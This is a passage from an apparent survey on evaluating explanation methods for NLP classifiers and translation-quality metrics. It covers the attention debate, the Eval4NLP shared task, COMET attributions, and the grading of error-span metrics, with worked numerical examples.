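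| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger trained on highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | not given |
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |

LIME comes close to the tagger without being trained on highlights. Thorne and colleagues report that a trivial baseline, selecting every word, has a precision of 18.5% for the premise and 35.2% for the hypothesis. Since this baseline finds every highlighted word, its F1 would be about 31 for the premise and 52 for the hypothesis. Plain attention scores below both F1 figures, and Anchors scores below the premise figure.

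All of this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the two can differ. The tagger got the best scores in the table even though it tended to mark words that are common in highlights, such as "man" and "dog", regardless of the reason for the label.

DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets with human rationales and proposed standard ways to score how well a model's rationales match them. One of these gives credit for a partial match if two passages share more than half of the text they cover together. People don't agree perfectly on rationales, and on the six datasets where the team measured agreement, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

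### Deleting words to test faithfulness

For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability the classifier gives to its chosen label, and r the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it from the text makes the classifier much less confident in its prediction. Its sufficiency is near zero, because the classifier is about as confident when given only the rationale as when given the whole text. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

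| Rationale for "not bad film" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| not bad | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |

Comprehensiveness alone rates "not" as a better rationale than "not bad", because deleting "not" leaves "bad film", while deleting both words leaves no evidence of either sentiment. Sufficiency corrects this mistake, so a test that reports only one of the two measures can favor the worse rationale.

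Attributions rank all the words, so testers delete the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on. They average the drops in output, which gives the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/L) Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k words) ], for k from 1 to L

The ranking "not, bad, film" produces drops of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.30, an average of 0.43, while "not, film, bad" produces 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, an average of 0.57. The second ranking scores better on the test even though it puts the irrelevant word "film" ahead of "bad", because removing "film" leaves "bad" in place, which keeps the output low. This happens whenever words affect the output in combination, and negation is a common case.

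A more serious problem is that deletion produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, such as the "I don't speak!" of the earlier translation example. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall simply because the input is unfamiliar. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

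The problem also affects LIME and SHAP, which build their explanations from altered texts. They may even have an advantage in a deletion test, which uses the same kind of broken text they were fitted to. Anchors reduces the damage by replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Another remedy is to delete the top-ranked words from the training texts as well and retrain the classifier, so that the test texts resemble its training data. But the retrained classifier may rely on different words from the original, whose explanations are being tested.

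### Planting the answer

The cleanest tests of an explainer use a classifier whose reasons the tester already knows. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues restricted two simple kinds of classifier to at most ten words per review and checked how many of those words each explainer found. LIME found over 90% on average, for both book and DVD reviews. A method that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction. The test did not penalize explainers for also listing wrong words.

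They also added ten artificial words to the texts as shortcuts. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the texts in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, the words were equally common in both classes, so a classifier that had learned to use them did worse there. The researchers then collected pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user looked at explanations, distrusted any prediction that depended on an artificial word, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. It chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with the rival method. The same paper reports that people also used explanations to identify and improve bad classifiers.

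Tests like these are convincing because the right answer comes from the planted words, not from human opinion or another explainer. But planted words are simple, and an explainer that finds one in a word-counting classifier may still miss a shortcut that depends on word order or on the relation between two sentences.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights usually don't show which words a prediction depends on, although they look like a ready-made attribution and need no extra computation. Across a range of language tasks, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that led to the same prediction. If a network makes the same prediction while attending to other words, its original weights can hardly be the reason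 for it.

A likely cause, according to DeYoung and colleagues, is that each word's vector already contains information from the surrounding words by the time a network applies attention. A high weight on "film" may therefore reflect the "not bad" that came before it.

The reply came within months. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the verdict depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account instead of the weights alone. They proposed four tests:

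- comparing the trained weights with uniform ones, to see whether attention matters for the task at all
- training the model repeatedly from different random starts, to see how much the weights vary anyway
- moving the weights, frozen, into a simple diagnostic model
- training a whole new model to reach the same predictions with different weights.

Alternative weights existed in some cases but did poorly in the diagnostic model. This suggests that the original weights carried information about the task that the alternatives lacked.

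These findings are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights aren't the only possible explanation of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that they can still be informative. Jain and Wallace also judged attention partly by its correlation with gradients, which have their own faults, so a low correlation could reflect a problem with either measure. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but accepts that they can reveal when a model focuses on the wrong part of its input.

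Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention correlates well with importance. Even for these tasks, they concluded from experiments with people that attention was unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. This finding concerns whether attention persuades people and does not settle whether it faithfully explains a model's predictions. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would not end soon.

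### Lawyers and language models as examiners

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) showed lawyers extracted rationales. They trained a classifier to predict from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights whether the court had found a violation. It reached an F1 of 0.77 on data split evenly between the two outcomes. They focused on two extraction methods. MaRC searches for a set of words that is short, sufficient and comprehensive. ISR runs seven scoring methods, including LIME, integrated gradients, attention and random choice, and for each document keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

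The first two columns below show sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better. The last two show the classifier's F1 when it is given only the rationale, which should be high, and when it is given only the rest of the text, which should be low.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
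| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Attention does about as well as random choice in the first two columns and best of all in the third. Attention also scored best when Namazov and colleagues deleted words and retrained the classifier, and ISR beat MaRC in that test. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the test. MaRC's lead in the first two columns is also less impressive because MaRC optimises quantities close to the ones they measure.

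A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases without the surrounding text and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's rationales did neither in nine cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "gift . b . annulment" or pieces of dates. Another lawyer, who knew the outcomes, had marked fewer and longer passages, often whole paragraphs, and the expert found these far more sufficient.

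The study is small, with ten cases and one judge, but the failures are too blatant to be a matter of taste. It is less clear what we can conclude from them about the classifier. It may depend on scraps of text that tend to accompany violations, in which case the rationales are faithful and the classifier is unfit for legal use. Or the extraction methods may have found fragments that happen to change its output when they stand alone. The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they also come from feeding the classifier incomplete text.

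Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with three open language models. The best result was a kappa of 0.40 for sufficiency, but its confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.71, is too wide for the result to be relied on.

*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model in place of human raters, on a larger scale, to judge explanations of models that classify or predict from tables of data. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods, including LIME and SHAP, on eight qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness, producing over 17,000 sets of ratings. Its ratings correlated well with those of 48 people (ρ = 0.693). However, that figure pools all eight qualities, so it would be high even if people and the model agreed only that explanations are generally clearer than they are actionable. Correlations for single qualities ranged from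 −0.894 to 1, but each is based on only four explanations.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had almost no relation to a deletion test (ρ = −0.127). They correlated much more strongly with stability (ρ up to 0.749), which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect SHAP's higher scores on both. The prompt also named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings on SHAP's reputation, since it couldn't assess faithfulness from the explanation alone.

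Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks also find it hard to verify their explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now favours methods it can check on concrete tasks, partly because simple techniques have sometimes worked better than complex ones. Among tests of word attributions, planted shortcuts come closest to that standard, because the tester knows the right answer before running the explainer.

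## Word-importance methods and controlled tests applied to metrics

Most explanation methods for classifiers need some adjusting to work on a metric, because a metric returns a number instead of a label. LIME and SHAP can handle any numeric score, but Anchors checks whether a label stays the same, so its user must first divide the scores into intervals and treat each interval as a label. Metrics also use different scales, so an attribution of 0.05 may be large for one and negligible for another. Researchers can standardise the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but Leiter and colleagues warn that altered sentences, which LIME and SHAP work with, may follow a different distribution from the originals.

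A metric also compares texts, so a translation such as "I don't speak Spanish!" may be wrong only because the source has "italiano". An explainer usually holds the source or reference fixed and varies the translation. Varying both at once can reverse the baseline, the score from which the attributions start.

Suppose the reference is the single word "Italian" and the translation is "Spanish". A hypothetical metric gives 1 to identical texts, 0 if only one of them is empty, and 0.2 to this pair. If the reference stays fixed, the baseline is an empty translation, which scores 0, so "Spanish" gets a Shapley value of +0.2. If both texts vary, the baseline is two empty texts, which score 1 because they are identical. The score falls by 0.8 from that baseline, and this is split equally between the two words, so each gets −0.4. A perfect translation, "Italian", would get +1 by the first method and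 0 by the second. Leiter and colleagues add that when the texts vary together, matching words can receive attributions of opposite sign.

Even with the reference fixed, the wrong word in this example has a positive attribution, though a smaller one than the right word would have. Low attributions therefore suggest errors, so researchers flip their sign before comparing them with the words that people marked as wrong.

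### The Eval4NLP 2021 competition

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results of the first competition in explaining a metric's scores, held the same year. Teams received source sentences and machine translations, without references. They had to score the quality of each translation and give every word a number, with the highest numbers on the words that lowered the quality most.

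To create the test set, three or four annotators per language pair rated each translation with a slider. Unless they considered the translation perfect, they also highlighted the wrong words that explained their rating, and the source words behind those errors. If the translation left something out, they highlighted it in the source. A word counted as an error if most annotators had highlighted it. The last two columns below give Cohen's kappa for the annotators' agreement on individual words.

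| Language pair | Sentences | With highlights | Kappa, source | Kappa, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 1,000 | 718 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Romanian–English | 1,000 | 665 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Russian–German | 1,180 | 1,061 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| German–Chinese | 1,410 | 911 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

These values are moderate, but Fomicheva and colleagues compare them with values of 0.25 to 0.34 from an earlier study where annotators also had to classify each error in detail.

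One Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The majority vote keeps "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", but no longer shows that "withdrawal" was a more obvious error than the others.

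The organisers used three measures. Suppose a system ranks the words of this sentence "withdrawal", "Austria", "on", "in", and then the rest.

- **AUC** is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct word. There are 3 × 7 such pairs, and only "on" and "in" are in the wrong order, so AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Random numbers would give about 0.5.
- **Average precision** takes the share of errors among the words ranked so far, each time the list reaches another error, and averages these shares: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.
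- **Recall at top-K** looks only at as many words as there are errors, here three, and finds two of them, which gives 0.67.

Six teams took part. The constrained track prohibited training on word labels, and the unconstrained track allowed it. The organisers supplied three baselines: random numbers, LIME applied to a trained metric called TransQuest, and SHAP applied to XMoverScore, which compares embeddings of the source and the translation. The table gives the AUC for words in the translation.

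| System | Source of the word scores | Et–En | Ro–En | Ru–De | De–Zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | attention trained on synthetic word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, unconstrained | training on human word labels | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| CUNI-Prague, unconstrained | training on human word labels | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | attention weights | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
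| Gringham | word similarities inside the metric | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| CLIP-UMD | LIME plus a detector of differences in meaning | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HeyTUDa | several explainers combined | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | SHAP on XMoverScore | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | LIME on TransQuest | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Baseline | random | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

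NICT-Kyoto won three of the four language pairs, and IST-Unbabel's unconstrained system won Estonian–English. NICT-Kyoto's recall at top-K was 0.73, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.57, in column order. To create training data, the team used machine translation on texts that already had human translations, aligned the two versions, and labelled the mismatched words as errors. The constrained track allowed this because no person had labelled the words. But the system had still learned to find errors, much like a metric trained to mark them, so its success is little evidence of how well methods that extract an explanation from a finished metric work.

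The LIME baseline did worse than random numbers on Russian–German and German–Chinese. An AUC of 0.40 means that the words it marked as harmful were correctly translated more often than randomly chosen words would have been. This is partly because LIME deletes words, and deleting a wrong word doesn't correct the sentence. Gringham's results are consistent with this. That entry used the same kind of metrics as the SHAP baseline but read the word similarities directly from them, and it reached 0.87 on Romanian–English, compared with 0.67 for SHAP.

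German–Chinese was the hardest language pair for every team. Most of its translations were good, so there were fewer errors to find, and neither it nor Russian–German had training data. The ranking of systems also depends on how the results are combined. Leiter and colleagues compared ranking by average score with a method that counts how often one system beats another on the same sentence. For recall on German–Chinese source words, the two methods ordered 38% of system pairs differently.

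### Why matching the highlights does not show faithfulness

None of the three measures uses the score that the explanation is supposed to explain. A team could have returned 0.5 for every translation, attached a good error detector, and won on the word measures. Gringham's German–Chinese results were close to this. The sentence scores had a correlation of −0.04 with the human ratings, but the source-word AUC was 0.64.

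Leiter and colleagues used BLEU to demonstrate the problem. They had another system translate each source sentence, used its output as the reference, and applied SHAP to the resulting BLEU score. On Romanian–English, the AUC was 0.83, against 0.63 for LIME on TransQuest, even though TransQuest's sentence scores correlated far better with human ratings (0.90, against 0.56 for BLEU). They then tried METEOR, another word-matching metric, with references made by looking up each source word in a dictionary. Even this crude version had a higher AUC than the LIME baseline on all four language pairs.

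BLEU gives no credit for a word missing from the reference, so an accurate explanation of a BLEU score will often point to mistranslated words. TransQuest's poor result has at least two possible causes. LIME may have misrepresented the metric, or TransQuest may have reached good scores from evidence that people don't highlight. Human highlights can't distinguish between these causes because they record only how people judged the translation.

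The benchmark can even penalise a faithful explanation, such as one that highlights a rare but correct name because the name lowered the metric's score. This explanation would be very useful to a developer trying to repair the metric. For someone who only wants to correct the translation, a plausible highlight is enough if it marks a real error.

Agreement with people is still some evidence about a metric if nobody trained the explainer to agree with them. Attention weights that pick out errors far more often than chance suggest that the network represents those errors somewhere, but they don't show that the score depends on the errors. The evidence is also weaker when researchers choose an explanation because it agrees with people. For example, a network has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and Leiter and colleagues report that the IST-Unbabel team kept the heads that were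 best at detecting errors.

### Attributions for COMET and its relatives

The competition covered metrics that work without a reference. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to COMET and to UniTE, a metric that encodes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. They compared attributions with errors that professional translators had marked in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English translations under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme.

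The study compared four attribution methods: the similarity between each translated word's embedding and its closest match in the reference or source, the size of the gradient at each word, attention weights, and attention weights multiplied by gradients. The best method depended on how the metric was built. For UniTE with both source and reference, attention times gradient worked best, with an average AUC of 0.693. For COMET, embedding similarity to the reference worked best, with an average AUC of 0.679. Recall at top-K was only about 0.35 for both, so the top-ranked words included roughly a third of the errors.

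UniTE's recall was higher with the reference alone (0.35) than with the source alone (0.29), and adding the source to the reference did not raise it further. COMET's best attributions also did not use the source, so Rei and colleagues suggest that such metrics may rely heavily on the reference and make little use of the source.

A difficulty with that inference is that the similarity method compares the word embeddings before COMET averages them and calculates a score. Replacing COMET's final network with one that always returns the same number would not change these attributions. Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how COMET combines its sentence vectors. Training COMET to predict ratings does shape its embeddings, so the similarities are somewhat relevant, but they leave out the step that produces the score.

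The team also tested serious errors by inserting a false negation, an invented passage, a wrong name or a wrong number into correct Chinese–English translations, producing 2,610 damaged texts. The attributions located these errors more easily than the mostly minor ones in the MQM data, and invented passages were the easiest. COMET's attributions were poor at locating negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues suspect that COMET, which encodes each sentence separately, gives two different numbers similar embeddings, and they note that other researchers had already observed such weaknesses. That outside evidence matters because a poor attribution alone could mean either that COMET missed the error or that the explainer did.

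### Feeding attributions back into the score

Attributions may also improve the metric they came from. Leiter, Nguyen and Eger (2022), in *BMX*, combine them into a second score and mix it with the original:

new score = w · s + (1 − w) · [ (1/n) Σ φᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here s is the metric's score, φᵢ are the attributions of the n words, and w is the weight given to the original score. The bracket is a power mean. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the lowest attributions dominate, so one bad word can lower the whole sentence's score. The paper's example is "Ich habe einen Hund" ("I have a dog") translated as "I have a cat", with a score of 0.6 and attributions of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the words of each sentence. The ordinary average of these attributions is 0.275. With w = 0.8, the new score would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.535. With p at minus infinity, the bracket would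 be practically zero and the new score 0.48.

The gains were large on the summarisation dataset SummEval, where BERTScore's average system-level agreement with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.309 to 0.431. The team had set w and p on about 200 rated examples from the same dataset. With those settings on a second summarisation dataset, BERTScore gained only 0.007 and the metric BARTScore fell from 0.758 to 0.684. In translation the gains were tiny, and COMET's average results were unchanged to three decimal places. For one language pair the team examined, the combined attributions were nearly the same for most sentences, so adding them hardly altered COMET's ranking.

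An improvement of this kind shows that the attributions contain useful information about quality, but it does not prove that they are faithful. LIME runs the metric on many altered versions of each text, so part of the benefit might come from averaging scores over similar inputs. It can also take up to a few thousand runs for a single text.

Since 2023, work on explaining individual translation scores has moved towards metrics that mark the errors in a translation. WMT's quality-estimation task that year added a track for finding errors and their severity, and Leiter and colleagues describe entries that prompted GPT-4 or fine-tuned smaller models. Some of these metrics calculate the score from the marked errors with a fixed formula, so a developer doesn't need LIME to estimate which words lowered the score. Why the model marked those words remains unexplained.

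### Splitting a score into linguistic factors

An attribution concerns one translation. To find out what a metric rewards in general, Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, fitted a linear regression to its scores:

m(x, y) = α · sem + β · syn + γ · lex + δ · mor + ε

For a reference x and a translation y, *sem* is a human rating of how well the meaning matches, *syn* compares the shapes of the two grammatical trees, *lex* is the overlap in single words, and *mor* compares word vectors adjusted to reflect grammatical form. The error term ε is the part of the score that the four factors don't account for. The variables are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.61 means a rise of one standard deviation in that factor goes with a rise of 0.61 standard deviations in the score, if the other factors stay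 the same. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains.

| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Word overlap | Morphology | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

MoverScore, like BERTScore, matches word embeddings, while BLEURT learns from human ratings. Word overlap counts more than twice as much as meaning in both matching metrics, although they were meant to overcome the dependence on shared words. Kaster and colleagues improved agreement with human ratings by 8% by averaging BERTScore with a metric that relied more on meaning.

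The coefficients describe associations, and good translations tend to share words with the reference, so the regression can't cleanly separate word overlap from meaning. It also explained reference-free metrics poorly, with R² between 0.30 and 0.39 for Chinese–English. For XMoverScore, this was partly because its embeddings of the two languages were badly aligned, which led it to give some correct translations low scores. Adding a factor for this to the regression raised R² from 0.39 to 0.68.

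Kaster and colleagues therefore tested word overlap directly. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase that used different words and with a copy in which they had shuffled the nouns. The copy of "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", for example, had "dive lobster" instead of "lobster dive". Across 1,452 such sets, the metrics scored the shuffled copies clearly higher. Some readers might also prefer the shuffled headline, since it is still understandable. On 100 sets from another dataset, where the wrong version could reverse who had bought a company, the metrics scored the paraphrases higher on average. Those paraphrases shared many more words with the original, so overlap was less likely to distort the scores.

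### Minimal edits and automatic attacks

Changing one thing in a text and scoring it again gives the clearest evidence of what a metric responds to. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) provides 34 templates for such edits, covering six text-generation tasks. One turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday". Another replaces Cameron with Kate as the director of *Titanic*. Others change numbers, drop phrases or jumble the word order.

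Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of edit should change the score. The test then compares the two changes:

difference = [h(edited) − h(original)] − [f(edited) − f(original)]

where h is the human score and f the metric's, both on a common scale. If people would take off 0.8 for the added "not" and the metric takes off 0.1, the difference is −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7, so the metric is far too lenient. Leiter and colleagues summarise the results: BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore all had problems with negations and antonyms, and MoverScore handled jumbled words better than BERTScore. These findings don't rely on an explainer, since the edit is the only thing that changed.

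Writing templates and collecting judgments takes work, so Leiter and colleagues tried to automate the search for weaknesses. They used three programs designed to fool classifiers by swapping a few words without changing the correct label. They ran these on 440 German–English translations that every tested metric had placed in its top third. An attack succeeded if the edited version fell into the bottom third. Two programs succeeded often, particularly against metrics trained on human ratings, which made those metrics look fragile.

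But three of the researchers read 240 of the successful attacks and judged that only about 9% had kept the quality of the original translation. The sample came from the edits that looked most and least similar to the originals, so 9% is not an estimate for all attacks. One attack turned "several hours a day" into "several calendar a dag", and a good metric should give that a lower score. The most cautious program made better edits but rarely succeeded.

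These programs suit sentiment classifiers better because many changes of meaning don't affect sentiment. "Bill is rich" and "Tom is rich" are equally positive, but if the source text is about Bill, the second is a mistranslation. An attack on a translation metric has to preserve the whole meaning, which the programs mostly failed to do.

Later tests avoid this problem by automating edits known to do damage. Leiter and colleagues describe a test by Yanran Chen and Steffen Eger that checks whether a metric scores a correct paraphrase above a sentence that closely copies the original but contains an error, such as a wrong name or number. Standard metrics often failed it. A metric that passes such tests may still miss kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

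## Metrics that mark errors in the text

Attribution methods estimate which words lowered a score after the metric has produced it. A metric can instead mark and label each faulty stretch of text as part of its evaluation, and give a score along with the marks. Most of these metrics follow a scheme that human annotators already use to review translations.

### MQM, ESA and RATE

Under MQM, the scheme behind the translators' marks in the COMET study above, an annotator marks every error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and rates its severity. The annotator doesn't choose a score. According to Lavie and colleagues, a formula generally takes off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A strict annotator might review "I don't speak Spanish!", the translation of "Non parliamo italiano", like this:

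| Marked span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | mistranslation (should be "We") | major | −5 |
| Spanish | mistranslation (should be "Italian") | major | −5 |
| ! | punctuation | minor | −1 |

The total is −11, and anyone can trace each point to a marked error. The marks still depend on the annotator's judgment. Marking "I" as a minor error instead would give −7, and marking the whole sentence as a single major mistranslation would give −5.

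Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out MQM's error categories and scoring formula. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, then scores the text on a slider from 0% to 100%. Marking errors prepares the annotator to score the text, but the marks don't determine the score, so they explain it less completely than MQM's marks explain an MQM score.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2025) uses a more detailed scheme called RATE. It has five levels of error severity, the lowest for negligible or arguable errors, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. RATE also derives an overall score from the severities.

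RATE annotators mark far more errors than WMT's. On the same translations, they found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators found only 21% of the errors that RATE annotators had marked. A separate round of ESA annotation found 52% of the RATE errors, so the annotation scheme can't fully explain the gap. Time spent probably matters too. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RATE experts took a median of 14 minutes per passage, compared with about 68 seconds for the ESA annotators who reviewed English–Russian translations for WMT25. When annotators miss a real error, a metric that marks it gets no credit.

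### Trained taggers and prompted models

Such a metric can be trained on passages in which people have already marked the errors. xCOMET, a successor to COMET with versions of 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, was trained on MQM annotations. It can compare the translation with the source, the reference or both. It labels words as part of minor, major or critical errors and also scores the sentence. In MQM the marked errors add up to the score, but xCOMET is trained to produce both, so its marks may not add up to its score.

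GemSpanEval, Google Translate's entry in WMT25, writes out a list of errors instead of labelling each word. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 to produce each error's text, severity and category. If the list only gives "his" as an error in "He took his coat and his brother's hat", a reader can't tell which "his" is wrong. The team therefore trained GemSpanEval to add neighbouring words, as in "and his", until the quotation occurs only once in the translation. For Chinese and Japanese, it adds single characters instead of words.

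The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the annotators' instructions. GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, both from 2023, prompt the model with a short description of MQM and a few annotated examples. Neither needs training, so a developer can switch to a newer model as soon as one comes out. The WMT25 entry AIP solved the problem of repeated words by having OpenAI's reasoning models copy out the translation with numbered tags around each error. An empty pair of tags marked an omission.

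Later systems vary what the model looks for. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) notes that a short list of error types can miss real errors, while a long one encourages false alarms. It therefore describes a system that first sets aside translations that need no further checking. For the rest, the system picks the broad categories that seem relevant and decides whether to use a compact, expanded or comprehensive list of subtypes.

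Some errors can't be marked as a single span. If a translator calls the same character "Anna" in one paragraph and "Hannah" in the next, the error is the inconsistency between the two names. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a metric that merges the errors from three passes by GPT-4.1 mini. The metric can detect such inconsistencies, but it leaves them out of its list of spans if they have no single position in the text. A developer who sees only the highlights would then miss an error that had lowered the score.

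### How to grade the marks

A metric rarely marks exactly the same characters as a person, so researchers need a rule for what counts as finding an error. In WMT25, Lavie and colleagues compared the marks character by character. Precision was the share of the metric's marked characters that the annotator had also marked, and recall was the share of the annotator's marked characters that the metric had also marked. A character marked with the wrong severity earned half credit.

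Suppose a metric reviews the Italian example and marks only "speak Spanish", as a major error. That makes 13 characters including the space. The annotator marked 9 characters in total, and the two overlap on the 7 letters of "Spanish", so

F1 = 2 × 7 / (13 + 9) = 0.64

If the metric had called the error minor, the 7 would become 3.5 and F1 would fall to 0.32.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object that this rule gives long errors more weight than short ones, although each mark in MQM and ESA stands for one error, whatever its length. The missed "I" is a major error, but it costs the metric only one character. They compare the rule with three others, all of which pair each of the metric's spans with at most one of the annotator's. Under exact match, a pair counts only if both spans start and end at the same characters.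 Under partial overlap, one shared character is enough for full credit. The rule they recommend, called MPP, gives partial credit:

precision = (1/m) Σ (overlap / length of the metric's span)

recall = (1/n) Σ (overlap / length of the annotator's span)

where m and n are the numbers of spans that the metric and the annotator marked, and the sums run over the matched pairs. For "speak Spanish", precision is 7/13. Recall is 1/3, because the metric fully covered one of the annotator's three errors. The table gives F1 for three possible answers, each consisting of a single mark with the label "major".

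| The metric marks | Exact match | Partial overlap | MPP | WMT25 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| speak Spanish | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Scoring by partial overlap doesn't distinguish a precise mark from one that covers the whole text. The WMT25 rule does, but it gives a score of 0.88 to a metric that missed two of the three errors.

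Nobody knows the correct ranking of real metrics, so Perrella and colleagues tested the rules on metrics they had deliberately made worse. They extended the marks of four language models by more and more characters on both sides. Under partial overlap the grades rose, because longer marks hit more errors by chance. Under exact match every model's grade fell to near zero after a small extension, which seems too harsh when people disagree about where an error begins. Under MPP the grades fell gradually, as they should when marks get worse.

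The researchers also deleted marks at random, which exposed a problem with averaging. In the MQM test sets, 18.9% to 77% of translations contain no errors, and a metric that marks nothing in an error-free translation gets a perfect F1 for it. If 6 of 10 translations have no errors, a metric that never marks anything gets 1 for those six and 0 for the other four, so its average is 0.6. The same metric gets 0 if the tester pools the errors from all ten translations and calculates F1 once. In the experiment, deleting marks raised the grades when the researchers averaged over translations and lowered them when they pooled the errors.

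These choices can reverse how a metric appears to behave. For the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM annotations, Lavie and colleagues' figures for AIP average 6.6% precision and 33.8% recall, so it seems to mark far too much. Under MPP, Perrella and colleagues give the same entry 35.2% precision and 10.3% recall, so it seems to mark too little. A few very long marks could explain both results, since they dominate a count of characters but not a count of errors. One version of AutoLQA, a WMT25 entry, ranked last of 13 systems under MPP when the researchers pooled errors and first when they averaged over translations.

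Popov and colleagues still use partial overlap as their main rule because they want to know whether a metric has found the right error. They argue that MPP gives too little credit when a metric and an expert mark the same problem with different boundaries. Partial overlap is a reasonable choice for a developer who counts errors, but it is less suitable for an editor who works from highlights, because the editor still has to do most of the searching when a highlight covers half the paragraph.

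### How close metrics come to people

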